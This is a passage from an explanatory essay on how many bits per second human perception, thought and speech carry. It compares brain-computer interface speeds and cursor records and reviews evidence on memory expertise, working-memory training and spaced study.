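By their own rule, however, some of it should count, because a bad throw changes the outcome. Suppose only one in 32 of her plausible throws would go through the chosen hoop. A successful throw then conveys 1 bit for the choice of hoop and 5 bits for the aim, counted much as Fitts counted bits for hitting a target. At one throw every two seconds, she reaches 3 bits per second. The objection is fair, since how much one counts depends on what the task rewards, but she remains well below 10 bits per second even with this correction.

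Jiang thinks the low figure is to be expected because it measures the slowest and most compressed part of the system. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn a few times per second, and practised routines in the brain and spinal cord carry out the movements with the help of feedback from the fingers. A faster connection to the brain could carry out each choice more quickly or reliably, but the person would still have to make the next one.

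People might also absorb a great deal without noticing. Against this, Zheng and Meister point to experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Tilting their heads let the kittens see lines across about 40 degrees of orientations, compared with the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly adapted to this range. Even if it had adapted perfectly, the kittens would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from months of looking.

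One kind of learning in kittens doesn't prove much about people, who pick up accents, faces and grammar without trying. But we can do the same arithmetic for human vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* puts the vocabulary of a 20-year-old American at about 42,000 words. At 50 bits per word, the most Landauer allows, that is 2.1 million bits in 20 years, or about 0.005 bits per waking second. So people can learn a lot over two decades without noticing, and without a fast stream of information.

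### Seeing a card or memorising it

Meister told The Transmitter that the fingers and the voice do not limit output much, because perception is about as slow. His evidence comes largely from the cube and card contests, which can't distinguish slow perception from slow memorising.

As a check, Zheng and Meister compare tasks with different retention times. Cherry had to remember his cube for about ten seconds and the card champion had to remember a deck for five minutes, thirty times as long, yet both rates were within a factor of two of ten bits per second. They conclude that having to remember for longer hardly affects the rate.

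That addresses the worry that information fades while people wait, but not the time it takes to store it. Storage may take the same time however long the information must be kept, just as packing a suitcase takes as long for a ten-minute trip as for a five-hour one. The contestant, the material and the length of study also change along with the retention time in this comparison, so the effect of any one of them could be hidden by the others.

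World memory champions are particularly unsuitable for settling this, because they have trained themselves to memorise. Zheng and Meister describe how the champions imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the items along the route. For each card or group of cards, a contestant has to recognise what she sees, turn it into something she can picture, and place it on the route. The calculation counts all of this time as perception.

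Her score also depends on the code she has learned. Suppose she can place one image per second. If each image stands for five binary digits, she memorises 5 bits per second. If each stands for ten, she memorises 10 bits per second although her eyes are no faster, but she has to know 1,024 images instead of 32. Miller found the same effect with chunks.

Other rows of Zheng and Meister's table suggest that memorising does slow people down. Recognising drawings and reading both had higher rates than the memory contests, and neither requires people to reproduce everything exactly. But Hick's volunteers had nothing to memorise, and they managed only about 5 bits per second. If people didn't have to memorise, the estimate for perception might rise to a few tens of bits per second, but nothing in the table suggests it would reach thousands.

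A cleaner experiment would use ordinary volunteers and the same cards in two conditions. The cards would appear one after another, with a pattern covering each before the next appeared, and the series would stop without warning. In the first condition, volunteers would name only the last card. They would have to recognise every card, since any might be the last, but could forget the earlier ones. In the second, they would recall the whole series. If each card came from a freshly shuffled deck, it would carry 5.7 bits, so people who could nearly always name the last card at eight cards per second would be perceiving about 45 bits per second. The difference between that rate and their rate in the second condition would measure how much memorising slows them down.

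### Inner speech and thought without words

Much conscious thought feels like talking to oneself, and psychologists have tried to time it. In 1962 Landauer found that people took about as long to recite familiar series, such as the alphabet, silently as aloud. This suggests that the mouth does not limit how fast people speak, but reciting the alphabet hardly requires thought, and people told to recite it silently may imagine themselves speaking.

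Rodney Korba got a very different result in 1990. He timed people as they silently solved short verbal problems, then had them expand their reasoning into full statements and compared the length of those statements with the time they had taken. By this measure, inner speech ran at the equivalent of about 4,000 words per minute, more than 25 times as fast as ordinary speech. At five bits per word, that would be over 300 bits per second.

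Korba's figure of 4,000 words per minute measures how long people's explanations are, and they may have made only a few choices while thinking. Musk would have his fast stream if people really selected words at that rate, but they produced the full statements afterwards and may have worked out some of the content while doing so. Abbreviated thoughts also depend on what the thinker already knows. The analyst may think "refunds again" in half a second and need forty words to explain the problem to a stranger who doesn't know about last quarter's chart. Jiang makes the same point about conversation, where a few words can call up a great deal of shared knowledge. A device that sent "refunds again" to an AI system would be useful only if the system already had the background, and then she could just say the two words.

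Reading speeds give a lower estimate of how much speaking aloud slows people down. By Brysbaert's averages, people read only 30% faster silently than aloud, and Murphy and colleagues' students could follow lectures at twice the usual speed. People can therefore understand language somewhat faster than they produce it. This doesn't show that they could also compose it that fast, since a listener doesn't have to decide what comes next.

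Not all thought consists of words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* notes that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others believe. The speed of inner speech therefore can't limit thought in general. But this doesn't show that thought is any faster without words.

Jiang gives a biological reason to doubt that thought is far faster than output. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume during evolution, but their rhythms have kept similar frequencies, perhaps because the brain has to keep time with muscles that work similarly in all mammals. This evidence is only suggestive, because a slow rhythm could still carry a lot of information in each cycle.

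The answer also depends on what counts as a hidden thought. While the analyst is choosing a word, her brain may activate several candidates, and an implant might detect them all. Sending all of them would raise the data rate without giving the AI system any more information about what she means. In Jiang's account, a person expresses a brain state only when she selects and confirms it. He expects attention, working memory and serial processing to limit how often she can do that, but he gives no rate.

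### Sampling a thought

In July 2026 Jiang wrote that the rates measured so far do not rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and that its size "remains an empirical question". Such a stream would be hard to measure because people can report it only through a slow channel, but psychologists have found a way around this problem before.

In 1960 George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters, but many felt they had seen more. Sperling then played a tone just after the letters vanished to tell them which row to report. People could name about three letters from whichever row he picked. Since they hadn't known which row it would be, they must have had about nine of the twelve letters available. The advantage disappeared when the tone was delayed by about a second. So people sometimes have more in mind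 than they can report, although here it was a fading image of letters they had just seen, not a thought of their own.

The same method could work for thoughts. A volunteer would get a task like the analyst's and have two seconds to think about the instruction she wants to give. The screen would then show one of thirty questions, chosen at random, such as whether to subtract refunds or which currency to use. She would have to pick one of four answers immediately. Afterwards she would write the full instruction at her own pace, and the experimenters would check whether her quick answer matched it. They would repeat this with many tasks, asking one question each time, so she would never have to express more than 2 bits in a hurry.

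Some answers would match because she guessed well, had settled habits or made up her mind on the spot. To allow for this, the experimenters would sometimes ask the question before she had had any time to think. Suppose 40% of her answers match in that case and 70% match after two seconds of thought. Thinking has then settled half of the points that were still open:

(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

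Half of the thirty questions is fifteen. If she had no prior leaning on them, each answer carries 2 bits, so she settled 30 bits in two seconds, or 15 bits per second. Any prior leaning would lower the figure.

A result like that would be close to the rate of ordinary speech, so a wider channel would add little. Gains of several orders of magnitude would require a result of thousands of bits per second. To measure a rate that high, the experimenters would need far more than thirty questions, because settling all thirty in two seconds is only 30 bits per second. They should also vary the thinking time. If she had settled six points after one second and still only six after five, slow thought would not explain this, and she would more likely have run out of room to keep them in mind.

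## What brain-computer interfaces have achieved as their channels widened

BCIs bypass the hands and mouth, so they offer another way to look for thought that runs faster than we can express it. If the hands and mouth were holding back a much quicker mind, people with good implants should eventually outpace able-bodied people who talk or use a mouse. So far, the best implant users control a cursor about as well as able-bodied people do with a mouse, and they speak at about half the normal rate.

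### From electrodes to words

Casey Harrell's speech is unintelligible because he has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* describes his implant. Four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, record from a part of his brain that coordinates speech. When Harrell tries to say a word, neurons there fire as if to move his lips and tongue. A decoder, a program trained on his earlier attempts, converts the firing into likely phonemes (the separate sounds of a language) and then into words and sentences. A synthetic version of his old voice reads them aloud. Implants for controlling a cursor work similarly, except that the person tries to move a hand and the decoder produces movements and clicks.

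Decoders lose accuracy over time because the signals drift. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating theirs, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company has since trained software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable, and some participants now need only about ten minutes a week.

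Jiang's three meanings of bandwidth correspond to stages along this path. The widest stage is the recording itself. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an article on a fan site, puts it at about 200 million bits per second from 1,024 electrodes, of which the implant can send about one million by radio. Next, the decoder has to tell apart the brain states that matter, such as attempts at different phonemes. English has about 40 phonemes, so each carries at most 5.3 bits. Someone who attempts 75 words per minute, with four phonemes per word, gets through five phonemes per second:

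5 phonemes/s × 5.3 bits/phoneme ≈ 27 bits/s

At one bit per character of English, what the person actually expresses is only about 6 bits per second.

Jiang points out that a wide channel can still be useful when the message is small, because the few relevant bits are spread through a lot of noisy activity. A decoder can also use some of the extra activity to predict what the person will say next, which saves her effort. But a better recording may also pick up words she is only reading silently, so she still has to confirm what she means to say.

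Confirming the decoded words also takes time. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains that Harrell can rate each decoded sentence and correct it with a cursor. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that Neuralink's engineers have tested software that detects when a person starts and stops trying to speak, so the person no longer has to press a button. But the software then has to tell which words are meant for other people.

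### About one correct selection per second

To measure cursor control, researchers use a grid of squares. One square lights up, and the person moves the cursor there and selects it. The score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds

where N is the number of squares. The formula subtracts one from N because it treats one square as a delete key. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, much as a wrong letter costs a typist an extra keystroke. On a 6 × 6 grid, for example, each selection is worth log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits. Someone who makes 60 correct selections and 10 wrong ones in a minute scores 5.1 × 50/60, or about 4.3 bits per second.

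Noland Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session in 2024 and 8.0 by May, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). In October 2026 the company announced that a participant known as P15 had reached 11.32. Chip.pl reports that the previous record was 10.39 and that three people beat it.

Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, the public version of the game, offers a grid of 35 × 35, or 1,225 squares. If P15 played on a grid of that size, each selection was worth log₂ 1,224, or 10.26 bits, and the record works out at

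11.32 bits/s ÷ 10.26 bits ≈ 1.1 correct selections per second, after subtracting errors

On the 30 × 30 grid used in an earlier version of the game, the rate would be 1.15 correct selections per second. If each of three click types counts as a separate option on the larger grid, the rate falls to 0.96. Under any of these assumptions, P15 made about one correct selection per second. The screen showed which square to select, so P15 didn't have to deliberate among a thousand options. The score mostly reflects how quickly and precisely someone can steer to a small target.

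Neuralink says, based on its own comparison, that this record exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people. Its engineers scored about 10 bits per second with a mouse in 2024, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* gives 8 to 10 as the typical range. P15's best run is therefore slightly better than a typical mouse score, but only two-thirds of the 17.1 bits per second that former Neuralink employee Bliss Chapman reached on a 35 × 35 grid, according to ElonX.

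Scores based on Fitts's law look lower for the same performance. In 2026, Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested 48 able-bodied people. With a mouse they averaged 5.17 bits per second when the targets lay in a circle and 6.03 when they lay along a line. It would be wrong to conclude that P15 is twice as fast as they were. Pino and colleagues use a variant of Fitts's index of difficulty, log₂(D/W + 1), and base the width W on how widely people's clicks scatter. Two random squares on a 35 × 35 grid are on average about 18 squares apart, so moving between them is worth

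log₂(18 + 1) ≈ 4.2 bits

Under the grid formula, the same movement counts as 10.26 bits. At 1.1 selections per second, P15 would score about 4.7 bits per second by Fitts's method, slightly below the mouse users' average. This conversion is rough because it uses the width of a square instead of the scatter of P15's clicks, but it shows how much of P15's apparent lead comes from the formula.

Arbaugh's case also shows that performance depends only loosely on the number of electrodes. In the weeks after his operation, some of the threads that hold the electrodes pulled out of his brain, and his best daily score fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2. Neuralink's engineers more than made up for the loss by changing how the software detected the remaining signals and turned them into cursor movements. In July 2024, according to ElonX, he reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of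 his electrodes (roughly 150) active.

### Handwriting, speech and typing

Early users typed by steering a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, published in 2017, tested this with three people. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, puts the speed of this typing at about 39 correct characters, or 8 words, per minute.

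In 2021, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury more than doubled that speed by imagining writing each letter with a pen. The review reports that he wrote 90 characters (18 words) per minute with 94% accuracy, which rose to over 99% after automatic correction. The researchers think that the brain activity for different handwritten letters is easier to tell apart than the activity for different cursor movements. If they are right, he gained speed by attempting movements that were easier to decode.

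In 2023, two teams reported much faster communication by decoding attempted speech. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes one team's patient, a woman with ALS. Edward Chang's team reported 78 words per minute for a woman severely paralysed by a stroke. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*.

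Harrell's system, which followed in 2024, was slower (*A Lost Voice Regained*) but far more accurate. According to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024), it got 99.6% of words right in its first session, with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary and another 1.4 hours of training data, it got 90.2% right, and further training raised this to 97.5%. Harrell then used the implant at home for nearly two years with no researchers present (*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*).

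Two other results from 2026 need more caution. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* covers an experiment in which two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, used a virtual keyboard without moving their hands. El Español reports what Neuralink calls preliminary results from its speech trial.

| Year | What the person attempted | Users | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
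|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Speech | Woman with ALS | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
| 2023 | Speech | Woman paralysed by a stroke | 78 | About 25% | Potentially 30,000 |
| 2024 | Speech | Harrell | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| 2026 | Speech | Harrell | 56 | Under 1% in formal tests | 125,000 |
| 2026 | Typing | Man with a spinal cord injury | 22 | 1.6% | Any word he can spell |
| 2026 | Speech | One Neuralink participant with ALS | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

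The highest speed in the table barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but the error rate of the fastest systems fell from one word in four to about one in seventeen. The best rate of correct words rose from about 58 per minute to about 71, which is still less than half of the 150 words per minute that people speak into a phone.

Harrell's speed rose by more than three-quarters with the same 256 electrodes, an increase UC Davis Health (2026) calls remarkable. Practice and better decoding could both have contributed. Neuralink's participant, whose implant had four times as many electrodes, was only a third faster than Harrell and made more errors. The comparison is weak because it sets one person's average over nearly two years against another's first week. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) stresses that the figure of 75 is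 an early result from a single participant.

By the speed-up formula, producing all of Harrell's words instantly would have made the same activities only about 1.18 times as fast. He communicated 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 per minute, which takes about 583 hours, or 15% of the 3,800 hours for which he used the system. The other hours included controlling his computer with the cursor and presumably a lot of listening, reading and waiting. The estimate doesn't count the value of anything more Harrell might say if talking were quicker.

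Words per minute also don't measure the delay before a listener hears anything. In March 2026, Neuralink's speech system still needed a few seconds to process the signals, according to Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !*. A delay like that can make it hard to interrupt or to time a joke, even for a user who speaks at a good rate. Some newer systems synthesise a voice directly, without first decoding text. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* reports that they can do this instantaneously and preserve the voice's tone, speed and volume. Tone can turn a statement into a question, so a synthesised voice conveys some information that isn't included in a word count.

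Decoding inner speech would bring implants closer to what Musk wants. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) describes a video in which Kenneth Schock, a man with ALS, imagines saying "I love you" and a computer plays the phrase in a copy of his former voice. He had to imagine saying it deliberately, because the implant does not pick up stray thoughts or memories. Other scientists decoded inner speech in real time in 2025, but their accuracy was unstable. Schock's single phrase is not enough to show whether inner speech would be faster than attempted speech.

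Musk wrote in October 2026 that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Speech implants would first have to double in speed to match ordinary talking. They may well do so, since better decoders and practice have already helped Harrell. But no results so far suggest that users will then reach several times the speed of speech.

### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

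Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims an information rate in sheep of over 200 bits per second, which the company describes as more than 20 times the rate first reported for Neuralink's implant. Engineers implanted the device in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, and played sequences of tones. A decoder then predicted from the neural activity which tones the sheep had heard. The engineers calculated how much information the predictions gave about the tones, allowing for errors. The rate was over 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, and over 100 with a delay of 11.

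To take an invented example, if the engineers played 70 tones per second, each drawn from eight equally likely ones, and the decoder identified all of them, the rate would be 70 × 3, or 210 bits per second. The engineers chose every tone, and the sheep only had to hear them. In one demonstration, the engineers represented each letter by five tones, played a sheep a text it did not understand, and recovered the text at the pace of a skilled reader.

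The experiment measured how well the device can pick up information that somebody else put into the brain. Neuralink's cursor scores measure what a person does in a task, so the ratio of the two results does not show which device is faster for its user. Even the demonstration conveyed much less than 200 bits per second of English, since text at an average reading pace carries only about 20 bits per second.

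The benchmark is still useful to engineers, who can compare devices without waiting years for clinical trials. Paradromics is also right to report delay alongside rate. In its Super Mario demonstration, an added delay of 200 milliseconds makes play clumsy, and 500 makes it impossible. A device with this capacity could probably transmit anything a person can say, provided the speech areas of the human brain give equally clear signals. Tests in sheep can't show whether they do, because a sound imposes a precise rhythm on the auditory cortex that an attempt to speak may not impose on the motor areas.

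Paradromics announced in October 2026 that brain recordings in two sheep had stayed stable for more than four years, and that a first study in people was under way. If the participants produce only about ten bits per second with a device that can relay 200 bits per second, we will know that the device's capacity isn't limiting them.

### Sending signals into the brain

The most successful device for sending signals into the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve. Baranauskas (2014), in *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, estimates that its users take in about ten bits per second when they recognise speech. The first users could make out some sounds but not words, and probably received only a few bits per second. The later improvement made an enormous difference to users because it let them understand speech. It restored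 ordinary listening, but there is no sign that they understand speech faster than other people do.

Artificial vision is much less advanced. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex directly, and Tesla North reports that the first version would give low-resolution vision, comparable to early Atari graphics. Musk hopes it will eventually surpass natural sight. Someone pouring tea needs to know where the cup is at every moment. The spoken descriptions that Zheng and Meister prefer are a poor guide for this, but even coarse vision might help.

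Touch can help in a similar way. Someone controlling a robotic arm by thought alone has to watch the hand to know whether it has gripped a cup. Jiang cites a 2021 experiment in which stimulating a person's brain to produce sensations of touch improved their control of such an arm. The sensations help because they provide the right information in time for the user to correct her grip before the cup slips. A small amount of information at that moment may help more than a detailed picture that arrives late.

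Some enthusiasts hope to go further and load a complete skill into the brain. Jiang argues that this treats a skill as a file, when much of it is coordination between a particular brain and a particular body. If a device copied the activity of a concert pianist's cortex into a beginner, the copied commands would fit the pianist's hand size, muscle strength, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes, not the beginner's. Someone learning to ride a bicycle likewise has to wobble, feel the wobble and correct it many times before brain and body settle into a stable pattern.

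This is a strong argument against copying a skill from one person to another, but a weaker one against a device that works out a pattern specifically for the person receiving it. Such a device would need data on how her muscles and senses respond, and the obvious way to get it is to have her move and record the results, which is a kind of practice. Jiang accepts that stimulation might shorten that practice by giving better feedback. He limits his argument to bodily skills and leaves open whether a device could write facts into memory.

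### The task, the decoder or the brain

Cursor scores have come close to those of able-bodied people, but speech scores are still well below theirs. If both eventually level off near natural rates, the cause could lie in any of three places.

The task can impose a ceiling of its own. In *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces*, monkeys used a 6 × 6 grid and selected a square by holding the cursor on it for 450 milliseconds. That time started counting only 200 milliseconds after the previous selection. Even a monkey with a perfect decoder and a cursor that moved instantly would have needed 650 milliseconds per square, so it could not have exceeded

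5.1 bits ÷ 0.65 s ≈ 7.9 bits/s

Selecting with a click removes the wait, but people still have to react to each new square. Neuralink is testing a "teleporting" cursor that jumps to the square the user wants. If a user took 250 milliseconds to react, about as long as Lam and Zénon's volunteers did, and everything after that were instantaneous, she could make four selections per second. On a 35 × 35 grid, that would be 41 bits per second, more than twice Chapman's score with a mouse. She would be pointing much faster, but that wouldn't show that she was thinking any faster, because she would have saved time only by not having to move the cursor.

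Decoders and recordings still limit some users. Hahn et al. (2025) examined 20 years of data from 20 electrode arrays in 14 people and found that, on average, only 35.6% of electrodes picked up neurons firing. The three best arrays gave signals approaching the quality of able-bodied mouse control, so other users could gain a good deal from recordings that good.

More data and bigger models may not be enough to close that gap. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. It did better on several tasks, but the researchers doubt that scaling it up will overcome the differences between sensors or the repetitive movements in the data. Chip.pl reports that Neuralink's attempts to pool data from several people have not yet improved live control.

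In 2014, Baranauskas wrote that about ten years of research on reaching for targets had barely improved information rates, even though each added electrode should in theory provide an independent channel. He blamed poor understanding of what neurons in the motor cortex encode, not a lack of computing power or electronics. Later gains fit his diagnosis fairly well. People communicated much faster when researchers decoded handwriting or speech instead of having them steer a cursor between letters.

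These results are weaker evidence about the brain's own limit. The implant users described here were all paralysed, and none spoke faster than able-bodied people do. Illness may also slow their attempts at speech. More importantly, most of these implants read activity that normally drives muscles. The brain may send commands to the mouth and hands at a pace that suits them, even if it forms ideas faster. If speech implants level off at 150 words per minute, Zheng and Meister could attribute this to a limit on thought, and Musk could attribute it to recording from the wrong part of the brain.

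A simple comparison would help to show what limits an implant user's speed. She could read sentences from a screen in one session and compose answers to questions in another, using the same decoder. If she were much faster when reading, choosing what to say would partly explain her slowness, and a wider channel would not remove that delay. If she were equally fast in both, the limit would more likely be the decoder or her attempts at speech. Researchers could then try a decoder for inner speech, count only the sentences she confirms she meant to say, and see whether she is faster than an ordinary speaker.

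## Whether adding memory makes people perform better

A speech implant increases the bandwidth between a person and the world without changing her memory. To test whether memory is the limit, we need people who gain memory while their eyes, hands and voice stay the same. If it is, they should perform much better. People can gain memory through expertise, training, notes and other aids and, in a few hospitals, electrodes in the brain.

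### What a chess master remembers after five seconds

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. Later experiments found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even on random boards.

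Chase and Simon think that the master had no more room in working memory than the beginner but filled it with larger chunks. A castled king with its rook and three pawns may be one item to a master and five to a beginner. Someone with room for about five chunks could remember more than 20 pieces if each chunk contained four or five. On this account, working memory holds a label for each chunk that leads to its contents in long-term memory. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they placed the pieces and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

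In Shannon's terms, the master has an advantage because real positions are partly predictable to someone who has seen thousands of them, so a few labels are enough to describe one. Labels don't shorten the description of a random position, because it isn't predictable.

Chess also gives some evidence that speed of thought isn't the limit. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but the moves they consider are better. Weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves.

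Knowledge does save time in another way, because a master recognises at once what a beginner has to work out. Ericsson and Charness (1994) write in *Expert Performance* that experts acquire skills that get round basic limits on both working memory and step-by-step processing. Expertise is therefore good evidence that beginners lack knowledge, but weaker evidence about which limit the knowledge relieves. Masters may also have had unusual talent to begin with. Giving one ordinary person more memory would be a more convincing test.

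### From 7 digits to 79

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) did something close to this in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*. Their volunteer, Steve Faloon, was about as typical an undergraduate as the experimenters could have hoped to find, according to Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*. He listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them in order. He could manage seven at first and 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

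At one digit per second, Faloon received 3.3 bits per second both before and after his training. That is well below the ten bits per second at which Zheng and Meister think people can think. What changed was how much he could keep, which rose from the usual 23 bits to

79 digits × 3.3 bits ≈ 262 bits

The gain did not require a wider channel or a higher limit on throughput, though he may have become quicker at encoding each digit, since he had only a second to do it.

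Faloon was a keen runner, and he learned to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. He could remember 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group made no sense as a time, he might treat it as someone's age. But 79 digits in groups of four make about 20 groups, far too many for working memory, so he also learned to arrange them in a fixed hierarchy so that he knew where to look for each one.

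In the early 1980s, Chase and Ericsson proposed that skilled people like Faloon store new information directly in long-term memory and tag it so they can retrieve it almost immediately. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch developed this into the theory of long-term working memory in 1995. According to the theory, an expert needs to keep only a few retrieval cues active to reach a much larger amount of recently stored material. This takes familiarity with the material, a system of cues and enough practice to do it quickly.

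Other skills fit this description. Chase and Ericsson mention expert telegraphers who could lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were receiving, and experts in mental calculation who could remember two or three times as many digits as most people. Interrupting chess players is a more direct test. If they kept their labels only in short-term memory, doing another task between seeing a board and rebuilding it should erase most of the labels. In 1976 Neil Charness found that such interruptions did little harm.

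Psychologists still disagree about the details. *Expert Memory* compares four theories and finds that chunking explains most of the chess results, but that template theory fits them best. In template theory, some chunks grow into larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A player might recognise a familiar opening as one template and fill in where the white bishop is. In all these theories, the gain depends on knowledge of a particular subject.

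When the experimenters switched Faloon from digits to letters after about three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. He had learned a way to remember long strings of digits, but his working memory was no larger than before. With another code and more practice, he could presumably have learned to remember long strings of letters too.

Knowledge can help people understand what they read as well as repeat digits. In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie had 64 schoolchildren read an account of part of a baseball game and then re-enact it with figures. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than good readers who knew little, so knowledge of the subject made up for weak reading. An analyst who knows her client's business has a similar advantage over a faster reader who doesn't.

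### Training working memory

One way to try to enlarge working memory is to train it. In a typical programme, people spend several weeks on memory tasks that get harder as they improve. Some are span tasks, in which people repeat a list from memory. Others are updating tasks, in which they keep replacing old items in memory with new ones, for example by saying whether each letter matches the one three letters earlier.

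People get much better at the tasks they practise, so researchers test them on other tasks. They express the gain as an effect size, g, which is the extra improvement over a control group divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of people's scores. If g is 0.5, trained people gained half a standard deviation more than the control group, on average.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined several meta-analyses. After correction for unpublished results, healthy adults who trained their working memory improved on other memory tasks by 0.14 standard deviations more than people who did some other demanding activity. If the two groups started level, that gain would put the average trained person ahead of about 56% of the untrained. The corrected effect on reasoning, language and other abilities was zero in every population. *The cognitive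 and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) covered 50 studies of a commercial programme and also found almost no effect on other abilities.

*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* also reports a small gain in working memory, but *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a six-week randomised trial, found no convincing gain even there. The most recent meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It analysed 55 studies of 3,492 healthy people. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by 0.18 and on abilities outside working memory by 0.12. Span training had no reliable effect on either updating tasks or other abilities, but the difference between the two kinds of training was only marginally significant. Studies had to have a control group to be included, but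 that group did not have to do anything demanding, so some of the gain may come from people's expectations.

It is tempting to conclude that working memory doesn't limit reasoning. The evidence can't support that, because the training hardly enlarged working memory in the first place. Suppose the correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 between working memory and reasoning were entirely causal. A gain of 0.14 to 0.18 in working memory would then raise reasoning by only

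0.14 × 0.48 ≈ 0.07 to 0.18 × 0.72 ≈ 0.13

Individual trials are far too small to detect this. Sala and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably, and nearly 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. The typical group had about 20. Meta-analyses can detect smaller effects, but for effects this small the result depends heavily on how the researchers correct for bias. The trials do show that a few weeks of exercises are a poor way to make people reason better. *Cognitive Training*, a review of the field, recommends that researchers look for other methods of improving cognition.

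### Spacing out practice

People can learn facts faster, without training any general ability, by spreading their study over several days instead of doing it all at once. In 2006 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues pooled hundreds of comparisons and found that people recalled about 47% of the material after spaced study and 37% after studying it all at once. In 2008 Cepeda and others taught more than 1,350 people obscure facts and varied the gap before they reviewed them. For the same total study time, the best gap raised final recall by 64% compared with no gap. The best gap was longer when the final test was further away.

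Spacing works well with self-testing, in which people try to recall an answer before they look at it. Alice Latimier, Hugo Peyre and Franck Ramus (2021) estimated that spacing out these tests, rather than doing them in one block, improves retention by 0.74 standard deviations. Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard (2018) found that self-testing also helps people answer questions they haven't practised, such as applying a principle to a new case. The average benefit was about 0.40 standard deviations, but it was much smaller for some kinds of question.

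| What people did | What the test measured | Effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained working memory | Other memory tasks, in adults | 0.14 | Sala and colleagues |
| Trained with span tasks | Other abilities | 0.01 | Fu and colleagues |
| Trained with updating tasks | Other abilities | 0.12 | Fu and colleagues |
| Spaced out their self-tests | Later memory of the same material | 0.74 | Latimier and colleagues |
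| Tested themselves instead of restudying | New questions about the material | 0.40 | Pan and Rickard |

The tests in the table differ, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable. It is also easier to remember what one has studied than to improve at a task one hasn't practiced. Still, anyone with 20 hours to spare would do better to learn the facts they need than to train their working memory.

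Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen make a more ambitious case for this in their essay *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019). They wrote an introduction to quantum computing with review questions built into the text, which readers answered again at growing intervals over the following weeks. They argue that memorising can help understanding, though many people regard the two as opposites, because people often fail to understand a hard subject when they haven't mastered its basic terms and notation. They compare this to trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words. A reader who has to stop and recall what each symbol means has little working memory left for the argument.

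The chess results support part of this. In *Chase and Simon*, his notes on the experiment, Matuschak concludes that players master chess by internalising increasingly sophisticated representations of the board. But chess masters learn their patterns by playing and studying games, and flashcards may not produce the same knowledge. Matuschak and Nielsen's data, which came from readers' answers to the review questions, are evidence that people can retain the basics with modest effort. There was no control group, so finding out whether remembering the basics makes people better at solving new problems in quantum computing would require comparing these readers with others who spent the same time in another way.

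### Notes, reminders and saved files

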